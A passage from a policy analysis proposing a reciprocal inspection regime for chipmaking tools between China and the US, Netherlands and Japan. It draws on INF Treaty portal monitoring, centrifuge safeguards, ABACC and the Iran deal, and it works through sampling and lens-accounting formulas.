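
Offering chip sales may win inspectors little access, because Beijing doesn't seem eager for the chips. In April 2026 Esposito and Sergi cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for the year. In November, according to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry. Both accounts may be accurate. Companies could have wanted many chips but received permission to buy few, since Beijing reportedly intended to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

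This reluctance doesn't necessarily extend to tools. A government that restricts foreign chips to build up its own chipmakers has a strong interest in keeping those chipmakers' scanners running. Servicing does that without exposing them to competition from imported chips. Beijing might still refuse to let an inspector into the fab in return, but it would at least want what was being offered.

China can also obtain relief without admitting inspectors to its fabs, as it did in its 2025 bargain with Washington over rare earths. As long as Beijing can trade minerals for relief, it has less reason to offer access. It could also threaten a new mineral embargo whenever a service licence was about to lapse, and American and Dutch officials might then renew the licence despite a failed inspection.

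The allies could reduce this danger by building up mineral stocks and other suppliers before the first licences expire. They could also agree with China in advance on how each side may respond to a dispute. For instance, if the allies suspended service at one company, China could suspend visits to that company's fabs but would not restrict mineral exports. Neither side could be sure that the other would respect such a limit. Starting with a few fabs would show each side how the other behaves when a renewal is in doubt, while a failure would still do little harm to either.

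## Setting up tool registries and inspections at toolmakers on both sides

An inspector visiting a site to approve the renewal of a service licence needs a list of the machines that should be there. China would have little reason to supply such a list, or to open SMEE's factory, if ASML's factory stayed closed. A symmetric system would therefore cover six foreign toolmakers (ASML, Nikon, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron) and four Chinese ones (SMEE, Shanghai Aishengna, Naura and AMEC). The Netherlands and Japan would have to join as parties, since the United States can't grant inspectors access to Dutch and Japanese companies.

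### Which tools to register

For scanners, the drafters can base the threshold on optics. The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure has a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of

R = k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k is a process factor that can't fall below 0.25.

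| Scanner | Wavelength | Typical best NA | Smallest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |

A threshold of 45 nanometres would catch immersion and EUV scanners from any maker and leave out the dry ones.

A scanner's wavelength and lens should decide whether it belongs in the register, because they rarely change. The entry should also record the scanner's speed and its overlay, the accuracy with which it places one pattern on top of another. Multi-patterning needs good overlay, so a threshold based on overlay could exempt fabs that make only older chips. But new software or a better wafer stage could push an installed scanner past that threshold. Registering scanners by their optics would include many that print car chips, but registration alone wouldn't restrict what they make.

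No such formula exists for etching and deposition tools, because their performance depends on gases, temperatures and recipes that a fab can change. These machines usually have several chambers attached to a frame that moves the wafers. Each chamber should have its own number in the register, since a fab could otherwise declare the frame and send some chambers elsewhere. Each toolmaker could submit all its models for 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced fabs use, and a joint technical group could decide which to include. Atomic layer deposition would be a good place to start because Chinese suppliers are weakest there. KLA's inspection tools don't shape the chip, so KLA could report its deliveries without anyone checking the machines in fabs.

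China and the three toolmaking allies already belong to the Zangger Committee, a group of governments that agrees on a technical list of nuclear equipment that should trigger safeguards when a member exports it. The Zangger Committee's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025) was issued on behalf of all four, among others. The committee's first list, in 1974, covered uranium enrichment equipment in a single sentence, and the committee added specific centrifuge components ten years later. A chip agreement could likewise begin with broad wording and add detail later. But the nuclear list applies only to exports, while China would have to accept a chip tool list for tools it sells at home.

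### What an entry holds, and when it ends

In Baker's sketch, the registry entry for each machine gives its location, technical specifications and unique identifier. A scanner's entry should also give the lens's serial number, the owner and operator, the hall where the machine stands, its status (in storage, running, idle or scrapped) and the date of the last check. It wouldn't need to include the fab's recipes, chip designs or customers.

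| Event | What the companies report | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The toolmaker enters the serial number before shipping | A count at the gate, or a surprise visit |
| Transport | The toolmaker gives the route and arrival date | A seal on the crate with the lens, and a GPS tracker |
| Installation | The fab confirms the hall and date | An inspector removes the seal and reads the serial number |
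| Storage | The owner gives the address | A seal on the crate |
| Sale or move | The old and new owners report it in advance | An inspector reads the serial number at both addresses |
| Upgrade | The installer reports the new capability in advance | A comparison with the toolmaker's record of upgrade kits |
| Scrapping | The owner gives notice | An inspector watches a worker destroy the lens |

The last step follows a rule from nuclear inspections. According to IAEA guidance for designers of enrichment plants, the agency treats a plant as capable of operating from the day its essential equipment arrives until inspectors have verified that the equipment is gone or no longer works. Under the same rule, a fab couldn't remove a scanner from the register by reporting that it had broken down. A scanner stripped for parts would also stay on the register until an inspector had seen what was left.

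Baker suggests that owners of AI chips could store old ones until they are obsolete. This would work badly for scanners, which stay useful much longer, so inspectors would have to watch old scanners being destroyed.

#### Upgrades that cross the threshold

A new chamber can upgrade an etcher enough that it has to be registered. Toolmakers should give every upgrade kit that could do this its own serial number, so that inspectors can ask where each one went. Tracking kits wouldn't reveal upgrades that a fab designs itself, as Chinese engineers have reportedly done with scanner software. The register should therefore also list tools that are one upgrade below the threshold, with only a serial number and an address for each. If an owner claims to have downgraded a registered tool, its full entry should stay until inspectors confirm that the owner can't easily reverse the change.

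### Counting scanners at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) watched each other's factory gates for almost 13 years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, which was legal. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars.

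The negotiators' solution was to let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The inspectors could watch its gates day and night and patrol its perimeter, but never go inside. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold an SS-20, and could use an X-ray system called CargoScan to find the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year.

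Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States had no plant still producing a lookalike and offered Magna for the sake of reciprocity. The Federation of American Scientists reports that inspectors there measured any declared cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres.

The first American team reached Votkinsk in July 1988, but the CargoScan X-ray system wasn't in regular use until the end of March 1990. Soviet officials had objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of data on magnetic tape. That month three railcars carrying missiles left without a scan, and the US secretary of state protested. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and resolved the dispute with technical changes.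 The Soviets had meanwhile opened one of the three missile canisters at the Americans' request, so the inspectors had another way to check when scanning failed.

Both portals stayed open until the inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records that the parties had by then amended their memorandum on inspection procedures 16 times. Baker found that the United States mostly confirmed Soviet and Russian compliance, apart from one later violation. The United States publicly accused Russia of developing the forbidden missile about five years after the work began, long after the inspectors had left.

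#### Applying the method to scanners

A scanner factory, like a missile factory, ships a small number of very large products. If Aishengna delivers 20 scanners in 2027, one will leave about every two and a half weeks. Even ASML ships only about one immersion scanner every three days.

But a missile left Votkinsk in one piece, and a scanner leaves its factory in many crates. Inspectors would need to follow one part that every scanner has and few companies can make. The projection lens is a good candidate. Over any period, the lenses at a factory should satisfy

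opening stock + lenses received = scanners shipped + spare lenses shipped + closing stock.

Suppose Aishengna starts the year with 3 lenses, receives 24, and ships 20 in scanners and 2 as spares. It should have 5 left, including those in unfinished machines. If inspectors find only 3, the missing lenses may be in two undeclared scanners. Inspectors would have to count the stock inside the factory, but could count deliveries and shipments at the gate.

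Lens makers would have to report their deliveries too, because the equation can't reveal a lens that went to a different assembly site. ASML's lenses come from Zeiss, so Germany would need to take part. A gate count would also miss any scanner that a chipmaker builds for its own fabs.

Portals at ASML, Nikon, SMEE and Aishengna would need 120 resident inspectors if they were staffed at the level of the INF Treaty. The work at the treaty's portal in Votkinsk was tedious. Inspectors sat 12-hour shifts, lived on about two and a half acres, and had to ask a day in advance to leave. Cameras and sensors could now do much of the monitoring, and a small team could visit when a crate large enough to hold a lens reached the gate.

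### Visiting a plant without exposing its designs

Permanent portals would be expensive for toolmakers that ship many smaller machines. The alternative is surprise visits, but toolmakers may fear that inspectors inside their halls would learn their designs. Operators of centrifuge plants had the same fear in the 1970s.

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors tried to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, but the operator turned them away from the centrifuges. From outside, they couldn't rule out that the plant was enriching uranium beyond the permitted level. Such disputes delayed a common approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

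The six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite project with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. The project ran from November 1980 to February 1983, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stand, and enter them only on a limited number of unannounced visits.

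According to *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), inspectors make 4 to 12 short-notice visits a year, at random times, to all but the largest plants. The operator must let them in within two hours, and negotiated procedures protect the company's secrets. In two hours, an operator can cover a sensitive part but probably can't rebuild pipework that has been producing weapons-grade uranium.

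According to the conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the approach was meant to apply equally to every country with the technology. It became the IAEA's first model for centrifuge plants, and Boyer was still teaching its access rules three decades later. But inspectors could miss an operator feeding unreported uranium into the plant and enriching it to a permitted level, because the hall would look normal. AMEC or Lam Research could similarly build extra etchers from unrecorded parts, so visits to toolmakers should include a check of incoming parts against finished machines.

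For etching and deposition tools, the parties could combine surprise visits with a waiting period. A toolmaker would report each registered tool when it was finished and keep it on the shipping floor for several days. Inspectors would come at random and compare the floor with the reports. If undeclared tools stand on that floor for a total of d days a year, the chance that at least one of v random visits finds one is

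P = 1 − (1 − d/365)ᵛ.

Four surprise visits a year have an 11 percent chance of finding a single undeclared tool that stays on site for 10 days, and 12 visits have a 28 percent chance. If the company ships 20 such tools at different times in a year, at least one is visible on 200 days, and 4 visits have a 96 percent chance of finding one. Surprise visits would therefore probably miss a single diverted tool but catch steady secret production, provided the company can't finish its tools in a building that inspectors don't know about.

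### Inspectors from the other side

The IAEA employs inspectors from many countries, but Argentina and Brazil chose to inspect each other. Both had enriched uranium outside international safeguards, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents began to build trust by visiting each other's once-secret enrichment plants. In 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's sites, using common accounting rules. That December, the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that added the IAEA's own inspections.

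The agency is still working after 35 years and has never reported a diversion of nuclear material, though some disputes about secrecy have persisted. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels and wouldn't let IAEA inspectors see them. The two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the surrounding pipes and connections.

A chip agency on this model would send Chinese engineers to ASML and American, Dutch or Japanese engineers to SMEE. These engineers would know what a working scanner looks like, so a company would have trouble passing off an empty shell as one. But they could also learn about a rival's technology from what they saw. That risk was tolerable between Argentina and Brazil because their technology was comparable, whereas ASML is many years ahead of SMEE. To limit the risk, engineers from rival countries could staff the gates, while nationals of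 countries with no scanner industry inspect inside.

ABACC also came after relations between Argentina and Brazil had improved under new civilian governments. Its success shows that mutual inspection can last once two countries have decided to stop competing. It is weaker evidence that inspection could work between countries that are still racing each other.

### How many registered tools to check

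Scanners are few enough to check one by one. The public count of Chinese imports is 343 scanners, so visiting each once a year would mean about seven visits a week. Etching and deposition tools are more numerous, so inspectors would check a random sample of them.

Suppose the register has N tools and D of the entries are false, meaning that the tool isn't where the entry puts it. If inspectors check n tools, each false entry stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All D of them stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᴰ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

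P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴰ.

With 2,000 registered tools, a 90 percent chance takes this many checks:

| False entries | Checks needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45 |
| 50 | 90 |
| 20 | 218 |
| 10 | 410 |
| 1 | 1,800 |

Baker's formula for AI chips assumes inspectors can draw the same item twice. It gives 45 checks for 100 false entries and 460 for 10, so this simplification matters only when the sample is a large part of the register.

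The right sample size depends on how many missing tools would be dangerous. A secret production line needs many etching and deposition tools. If the smallest useful line needed 30 of them (an invented figure), about 148 checks would give a 90 percent chance of detecting their removal from declared sites. A single missing scanner is more serious, which is another reason to check scanners individually.

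Checking a new small sample each year also helps, but slowly. If inspectors make 45 checks a year and the same 10 entries stay false, they have a 20 percent chance of finding at least one of them in the first year, 68 percent within five years and 90 percent within ten.

The sample must also cover the whole country. If the 2,000 tools were spread evenly across 40 fabs, inspectors checking 45 tools at random would have to visit about 27 of the fabs. Choosing four fabs at random and checking all 200 tools there would be cheaper, but if all the false entries were at one fab, inspectors would have only a 10 percent chance of choosing it.

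A fab could remove a tool's valuable parts and leave the frame in place, so a matching serial number doesn't prove that the tool is complete. IAEA inspectors face a similar problem when someone removes a few rods from a fuel assembly. Inspectors should therefore ask the fab to process a test wafer on some of the sampled tools. They should also pick machines on the floor and look them up in the register, to find tools that nobody entered. Neither check would detect a tool in a building that inspectors don't visit.

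### Whether China could accept this

China already admits international inspectors to part of its civilian industry. China and the United States both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both countries. China also has an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, though as a nuclear-weapon state it could choose which measures to accept. Beijing therefore doesn't reject industrial inspection in principle, but the inspectors it admits under these agreements work for international organisations and don't visit companies that Washington is trying to hold back.

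SMEE has been on the US Entity List since 2022, so sending American cameras or seals to its factory would probably require an export licence. The inspection records would be a bigger problem, because lens deliveries would show American officials which suppliers to target. China could ask for a promise that nobody would use inspection data for export controls, but officials who had read the records would still know who the suppliers were. It would help to identify suppliers by code number in the records and keep their names in a sealed file that could be opened only if both sides agreed. China could also insist that Washington impose no new penalties on a toolmaker's suppliers as long as the toolmaker passed its inspections.

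State companies largely own SMEE, so Beijing can easily collect its declarations by ordering it to open its books. But Beijing can also order SMEE, the buyer and the lens maker to keep matching false records, which makes the declarations harder to trust. ASML's management would find it harder to falsify records, because auditors check its accounts and shareholders could sue over false ones. Even if both sides followed the same rules, allied governments would therefore need more physical checks to be as confident in China's register as in their own. Chinese officials could reply that ASML already follows Dutch and American orders on where it may sell, so it isn't fully independent of governments either.

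Military customers are a problem for both sides. The operator of a fab that makes chips for weapons may not want the fab's address in a foreign database, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. During an inspection, the operator could lead inspectors to the scanner along a screened path and cover the other machines.

### Whether the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could

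If each side's inspectors could walk freely through the other's factories, China would probably gain more technical knowledge, because the allies have more technology to lose. If inspectors only counted machines at the gate, those outside ASML's factory would learn little about how its scanners work. The allies would learn more from these counts than China would, because China has more unknown machines. For example, allied inspectors outside SMEE's factory would learn how many scanners it ships, which outsiders can now only estimate.

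ASML should prefer a rule that keeps inspectors out of its assembly halls to a confidentiality clause, which offers less protection. Britain's agreement with the IAEA, published by the UK Government, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Such a clause can bind an international civil servant, but it would do little to restrain an engineer who returns from an inspection to a competitor's country.

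The Dutch government has dealt with this kind of bargain before, at Almelo. Walker found that in late 1981 Britain and West Germany, its partners in the plant, feared the Dutch would settle with the inspectors alone and against their wishes. The allies could split over chip tools too. ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies have different secrets and different stakes in the Chinese market, so Beijing could offer one government better terms than the others. The allies would first need to agree on a common position, which could take years. Japan, which also took part in the Hexapartite project, would have to weigh the same risks for Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

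Magna is an encouraging precedent for the United States, because a privately run plant there had Soviet and later Russian inspectors at its gate for almost 13 years. American companies also have experience with international reporting. When the US government proposed its rules for the Additional Protocol, it expected about 129 respondents to spend 3,357 hours a year on them, or 26 hours each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Draft Handbook for Sites*. A toolmaker that had to report every shipment, move and upgrade would need far more time. Congress would probably also have to pass a law requiring companies to take part, and Baker lists the wish to avoid new legislation among the pressures that shaped nuclear verification.

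#### Unequal burdens

Equal inspection rights wouldn't create the same amount of work for both sides. Under the INF Treaty, the United States declared 31 sites on its territory and the Soviet Union declared 133. The State Department counts 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. That is roughly 6 inspections for each Soviet site and 17 for each American one, although inspectors also visited bases in allied countries.

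The allies have more chipmaking companies and machines than China, so negotiators would have to decide whether each side should make the same number of checks or be able to detect the same number of false entries. Suppose China registered 2,000 etching and deposition tools and the allies 20,000, and each side made 45 checks a year. If 5 percent of the entries in each registry were false, each side would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. But 5 percent is 100 tools in China and 1,000 among the allies. To have the same chance of detecting 100 false entries in the allies' registry, China would need about 455 checks. Beijing could fairly ask for that many, but allied companies would also have a fair objection to ten times as many interruptions.

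A country may also demand inspection rights and then not use them. When the INF inspections ended, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START, a treaty on long-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reports that Russia had not used its matching option to monitor an American plant. China might similarly insist on portals at both ASML and Nikon but staff only one.

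#### Machines in Taiwan and South Korea

Many of the allies' most advanced tools are in TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and Samsung's and SK hynix's fabs in South Korea, rather than in the United States, the Netherlands or Japan. If a register left these tools out, China would learn little from it about how many AI chips American companies can obtain. South Korea could sign the agreement, but Taiwan would find it very hard to, because Beijing claims the island as its own territory. Taipei also would not admit Chinese inspectors to its most important industry.

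The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan isn't a member of the agency. An international inspectorate could check TSMC's scanners on the same basis and give both sides only the results. Without some such arrangement, China would see tools leave ASML for Taiwan but couldn't track them from there, just as the allies today can't track a scanner once it leaves SMEE.

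## Tracking tools that a state builds for itself

Counting scanners at a factory gate works because toolmakers have to ship them to customers. A laboratory that builds a scanner and uses it in the same building ships nothing, so there is no vendor's sales record and no delivery for a buyer to confirm.

A chipmaker can build a scanner for its own fab or have an affiliated company do it. Any invoice for the scanner isn't independent evidence if the same people control the seller and the buyer. A workshop can also rebuild an imported machine or use its parts in a new one. The vendor's records would still list the old scanner, and no foreign company would have a record of the new one.

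### What is known about the EUV prototype

The best-known Chinese example is a state project that uses parts from imported machines. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, according to two people with knowledge of the project. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, as the team failed to build one as small as ASML's most advanced EUV machines, which are about the size of a school bus.

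The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. The two people said that China salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. Reuters found older ASML lithography equipment still listed for auction on a Chinese site in October 2025.

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed to international media in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The claim that the prototype is entirely Chinese-made has much weaker support. 陳 relays it in *ASML首遭中國技術挑戰！繞道LDP技術點亮國產EUV原型機！* from an Indian television channel's unnamed sources, and it contradicts Reuters' account of salvaged parts.

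The immersion scanners that Chinese fabs are testing have unclear origins. Their developer, Yuliangsheng, is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that company records list Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address as Shanghai Aishengna. Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and about $1 billion in registered capital, but no website.

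| Claim | Source | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| China is developing EUV machines | Reuters' unnamed sources | Huawei's Richard Yu said so publicly |
| A prototype produces EUV light | Two unnamed people | None; Huawei and the Chinese authorities didn't respond to Reuters |
| The prototype contains Nikon and Canon parts | Two unnamed people | None; Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was unaware of such reports |
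| Aishengna is mass-producing immersion scanners | One unnamed person, after a similar report by The Information | Records confirm the company's owners and address, but not its output |

Even the planned output is uncertain. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, The Information reported about five machines for 2026, while the Financial Times reported 12. The two outlets may have counted different things, such as finished machines and deliveries.

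The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that Beijing has often overstated its progress in chipmaking equipment (*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, 2025). Under an agreement, a company that now wants to look independent of foreign suppliers would instead have a reason to understate its output. Inspectors could use the company's earlier claims to question a low declaration, but those claims would not be a reliable starting count.

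### Counting parts

If inspectors can't follow a machine from seller to buyer, they can follow the parts it needs. The most useful part to count is one that few companies can make, that has no other use, and that normally stays in the machine for the machine's lifetime.

| Part | Who makes it | Whether China still imports it | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection lens, or a set of mirrors for EUV | Zeiss; Fujian Zhiqi Photonics is developing a Chinese lens, and an institute in Changchun works on EUV optics | Yuliangsheng reportedly uses Zeiss lenses | None for a finished lens, though the polishing equipment can make other precision optics |
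| Light source | Cymer and Gigaphoton; Beijing RSLaser is developing a Chinese one | Reportedly still dependent on foreign makers | Few for a complete scanner laser; related lasers serve medicine and industry |
| Wafer stage, which moves the wafer under the lens | ASML and Nikon for their own scanners; Beijing U-Precision has developed stages for SMEE | Unclear | Similar stages work in other precision machines |
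| Measuring system, which tracks the stage's position | Specialist makers of laser interferometers and optical encoders | Unclear | Machine tools, calibration and research |

The lens is again the best part to track. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yuliangsheng's main scanner uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Industry insiders think Yuliangsheng may have bought them on China's second-hand market, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times report.

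If so, each of these Chinese scanners probably contains the lens of an older ASML machine. Building one then doesn't increase the number of lenses in China, and an analyst who counted both machines would overstate the country's capacity. If the lens still has its serial number, ASML and Zeiss could work out which scanner it came from, so foreign records would still be useful for some machines that no foreign company sold.

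Lens supply can also help check production claims. Aishengna would need 20 lenses to build 20 scanners in 2027. If second-hand dealers can't find that many, Aishengna will miss its target unless a Chinese lens maker is further ahead than public reports suggest. Huawei's investment arm has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, but TecnoAndroid expects the company's lenses to take years to mature.

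Light sources are harder to count. Fabs replace worn laser modules, so a plant may make many more modules than there are scanners. The makers of EUV sources are also changing. Langdao Silex, which came out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a source at a Shanghai industry fair in 2026 and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. It didn't switch the device on, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that the company's investors include SMIC Capital and that its staff expect to need three to five years to prepare for production.

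Langdao says 90 percent of its components are domestic but hasn't said whether it means their number or their value. Verification would depend more on which parts make up the other 10 percent. A foreign company that supplies one indispensable part could report how many it sells, even if the part is a tiny share of the cost.

Inspectors could count wafer stages to check their count of lenses. Measuring systems have too many other buyers for inspectors to learn much from their sales, although a laboratory's order for several of the most accurate ones would be worth asking about.

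### How the IAEA monitored Iran's centrifuge workshops

The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran made its own gas centrifuges, so the IAEA had no foreign seller's records to count them from and counted their parts instead.

A centrifuge enriches uranium inside a rotor tube that spins at very high speed. Some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. These parts contain no uranium, so ordinary nuclear accounting doesn't cover them. The text published by the UN Security Council (2016) filled this gap with three obligations:

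1. Iran would give the IAEA an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside centrifuges, and report every change.
2. Inspectors could count and number each part, and use seals and cameras to keep track of it.
3. Iran would declare every place and machine that made these parts. The machines included flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin tubes, filament-winding machines, which wind fibre into tubes, and the mandrels around which both work.

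The IAEA could monitor the declared machines continuously to check that Iran used them only for permitted centrifuges. For 15 years it could also watch Iran's stored centrifuges, which Iran could take out only to replace failed or damaged ones.

The rules covered the production equipment, the parts and the finished centrifuges. To get an unrecorded centrifuge, Iran would have had to deceive the inspectors about a declared machine or hide another one. A chip agreement could apply the same method to lens polishing machines, lenses and scanners.

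#### How the knowledge was lost

Iran abandoned the last of its commitments under the deal on 23 February 2021, but a temporary arrangement kept the cameras running for a few months. Under it, Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over at an unspecified later date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021).

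The last extension of the stopgap ended on 24 June 2021. In September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that Iran's lack of cooperation was "seriously compromising" the agency's continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of Iran's nuclear activities (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*). In June 2022 Iran had all of the deal's monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency can't restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made.

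Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants until June 2025. They knew these plants held over 20,000 centrifuges, but not how many more Iran had made and kept elsewhere. They lost access to the plants after the attacks that month. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not provide information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges or on whether Iran was still making them.

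A new inventory wouldn't have closed the gap, because inspectors would have counted only what Iran showed them. The number of parts that a state could have made unseen is

G = c × t,

where c is the most that its workshops can make in a year and t is the length of the gap in years. A plant that can make eight lenses a year could produce about 11 in 16 months, the time between Iran's withdrawal and the removal of the equipment. By the IAEA's report of June 2026, the gap was more than five years long, enough for about 42 lenses.

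Drafters could reduce this risk by having the cameras send encrypted recordings to a third country every day. China could still stop new recordings, but it couldn't withhold the old ones as Iran did. Cost need not be an obstacle, although China's industry is far larger than Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA put the cost of applying the Additional Protocol and monitoring the deal in Iran at €10.4 million a year, roughly a sixth of the price of one immersion scanner.

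Beijing may worry more about the safety of its plants. Israel's attacks in June 2025 hit a centrifuge workshop at Esfahan where the IAEA had once had cameras, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025). Other strikes hit a research centre in Tehran and destroyed two buildings at a workshop in Karaj. Whether or not Israel used anything that inspectors had learned, Chinese officials could fear that an attacker would use a list of lens plants to choose targets.

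### A balance of lenses

Suppose a Chinese plant makes eight projection lenses in a year. Five go into declared scanners, one is a spare, and the company reports that it scrapped the other two. The account balances:

8 = 5 + 1 + 2.

But if nobody saw the scrap, the two lenses could be in undeclared scanners. That would be 40 percent of a five-machine year. In general, the largest possible number of undeclared scanners is

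U = P − S − R − D,

where P is the number of lenses produced, S the number that inspectors have seen in scanners, R the number of spares they have seen, and D the number they have seen destroyed. The result depends heavily on what inspectors saw.

| What inspectors saw | Possible undeclared scanners | Share of the five declared |
|---|---|---|
| Five scanners, the spare and both scrapped lenses | 0 | 0% |
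| Five scanners, the spare and one scrapped lens | 1 | 20% |
| Five scanners and the spare | 2 | 40% |
| Five scanners only | 3 | 60% |

A new lens maker will probably reject many lenses while it learns, so high scrap figures wouldn't be suspicious in themselves. The maker could therefore believably explain missing lenses as scrap. If the plant grew to 32 lenses a year and still reported a quarter of them as scrap, eight a year could disappear.

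A company could polish a rejected lens again, so a report that the lens failed a test doesn't prove that it will never work. At little cost, the company could keep every rejected lens under seal until an inspector comes to watch its destruction. The inspector should see all the glass elements inside the lens, since a technician might otherwise build one good lens from the usable elements of two bad ones.

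#### Using several parts

A scanner needs more than a lens, so counts of other parts can lower the estimate. If uᵢ is the number of missing parts of kind i and each scanner needs aᵢ of them, the missing parts are enough for at most

U = min(u₁/a₁, u₂/a₂, …)

complete scanners, rounded down. For example, suppose that two lenses, three lasers and one wafer stage are missing, and each scanner needs one of each. The missing parts could then make only one scanner.

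That limit holds only if the initial inventories were complete and inspectors know every source of each part. A wafer stage from a dismantled ASML scanner would raise the limit to two. Inspectors should also carry missing parts forward from year to year, because a company could hide two lenses in 2028 and obtain the stages in 2030.

The account would still balance if the plant made ten lenses but reported only eight. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the glass blanks that entered the plant with the elements that left it, or put cameras on the polishing machines. This is why the Iran deal covered flow-forming machines as well as rotor tubes.

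### Staff, materials and test wafers

People can reveal a project that has no commercial records. Reuters learned of the EUV prototype from people who knew about it, despite strict secrecy. Some recruits worked under false names with matching identity cards, so a staff list might not help inspectors. European privacy laws also limit ASML's ability to track former employees.

The work and recruitment of specialists still leave public traces. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, leads a team at a Shanghai optics institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The Changchun institute advertised uncapped salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. Inspectors can use this evidence to decide where to ask questions, but not to work out how many machines exist.

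CNAS argues that if foreign companies stopped maintaining China's scanners, China would have to divide its few top lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones. If several such engineers left a declared fab at once, inspectors could ask where they went. Interviews would be of limited use if the engineers feared punishment.

The laboratory's own records would be more precise. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, and a camera films each desk. The recordings could show which imported parts the team dismantled and which it rebuilt. China would probably not share them, because they would also show how the team copied foreign technology.

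#### What purchases can show

Records of material purchases are less useful for detecting hidden machines when more declared machines use the same material. If two hidden immersion scanners each used as much resist as one of the 343 in the public count, total demand would rise by only about 0.6 percent, which a buyer could explain as waste.

EUV materials are more revealing for now. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. A large Chinese order for EUV resist, or for the blank plates used to make EUV masks, would therefore suggest that a domestic machine was approaching regular use. Small orders could be for research. This evidence would lose its value once China had declared EUV machines or made the materials itself.

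Test wafers could help inspectors identify individual scanners. Engineers print measurement marks on these wafers to check focus and overlay, and each scanner leaves slightly different errors. Inspectors could keep a test wafer from every declared scanner and compare it with a wafer of doubtful origin. The method would need trials first, because fabs correct these errors and later steps cover the marks.

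### When a prototype becomes a production tool

Researchers would want an exemption for experimental machines, since they modify them constantly and don't want rivals to see the designs. But if a scanner is exempt whenever its owner calls it a prototype, a state could use exempt scanners to run a small production line.

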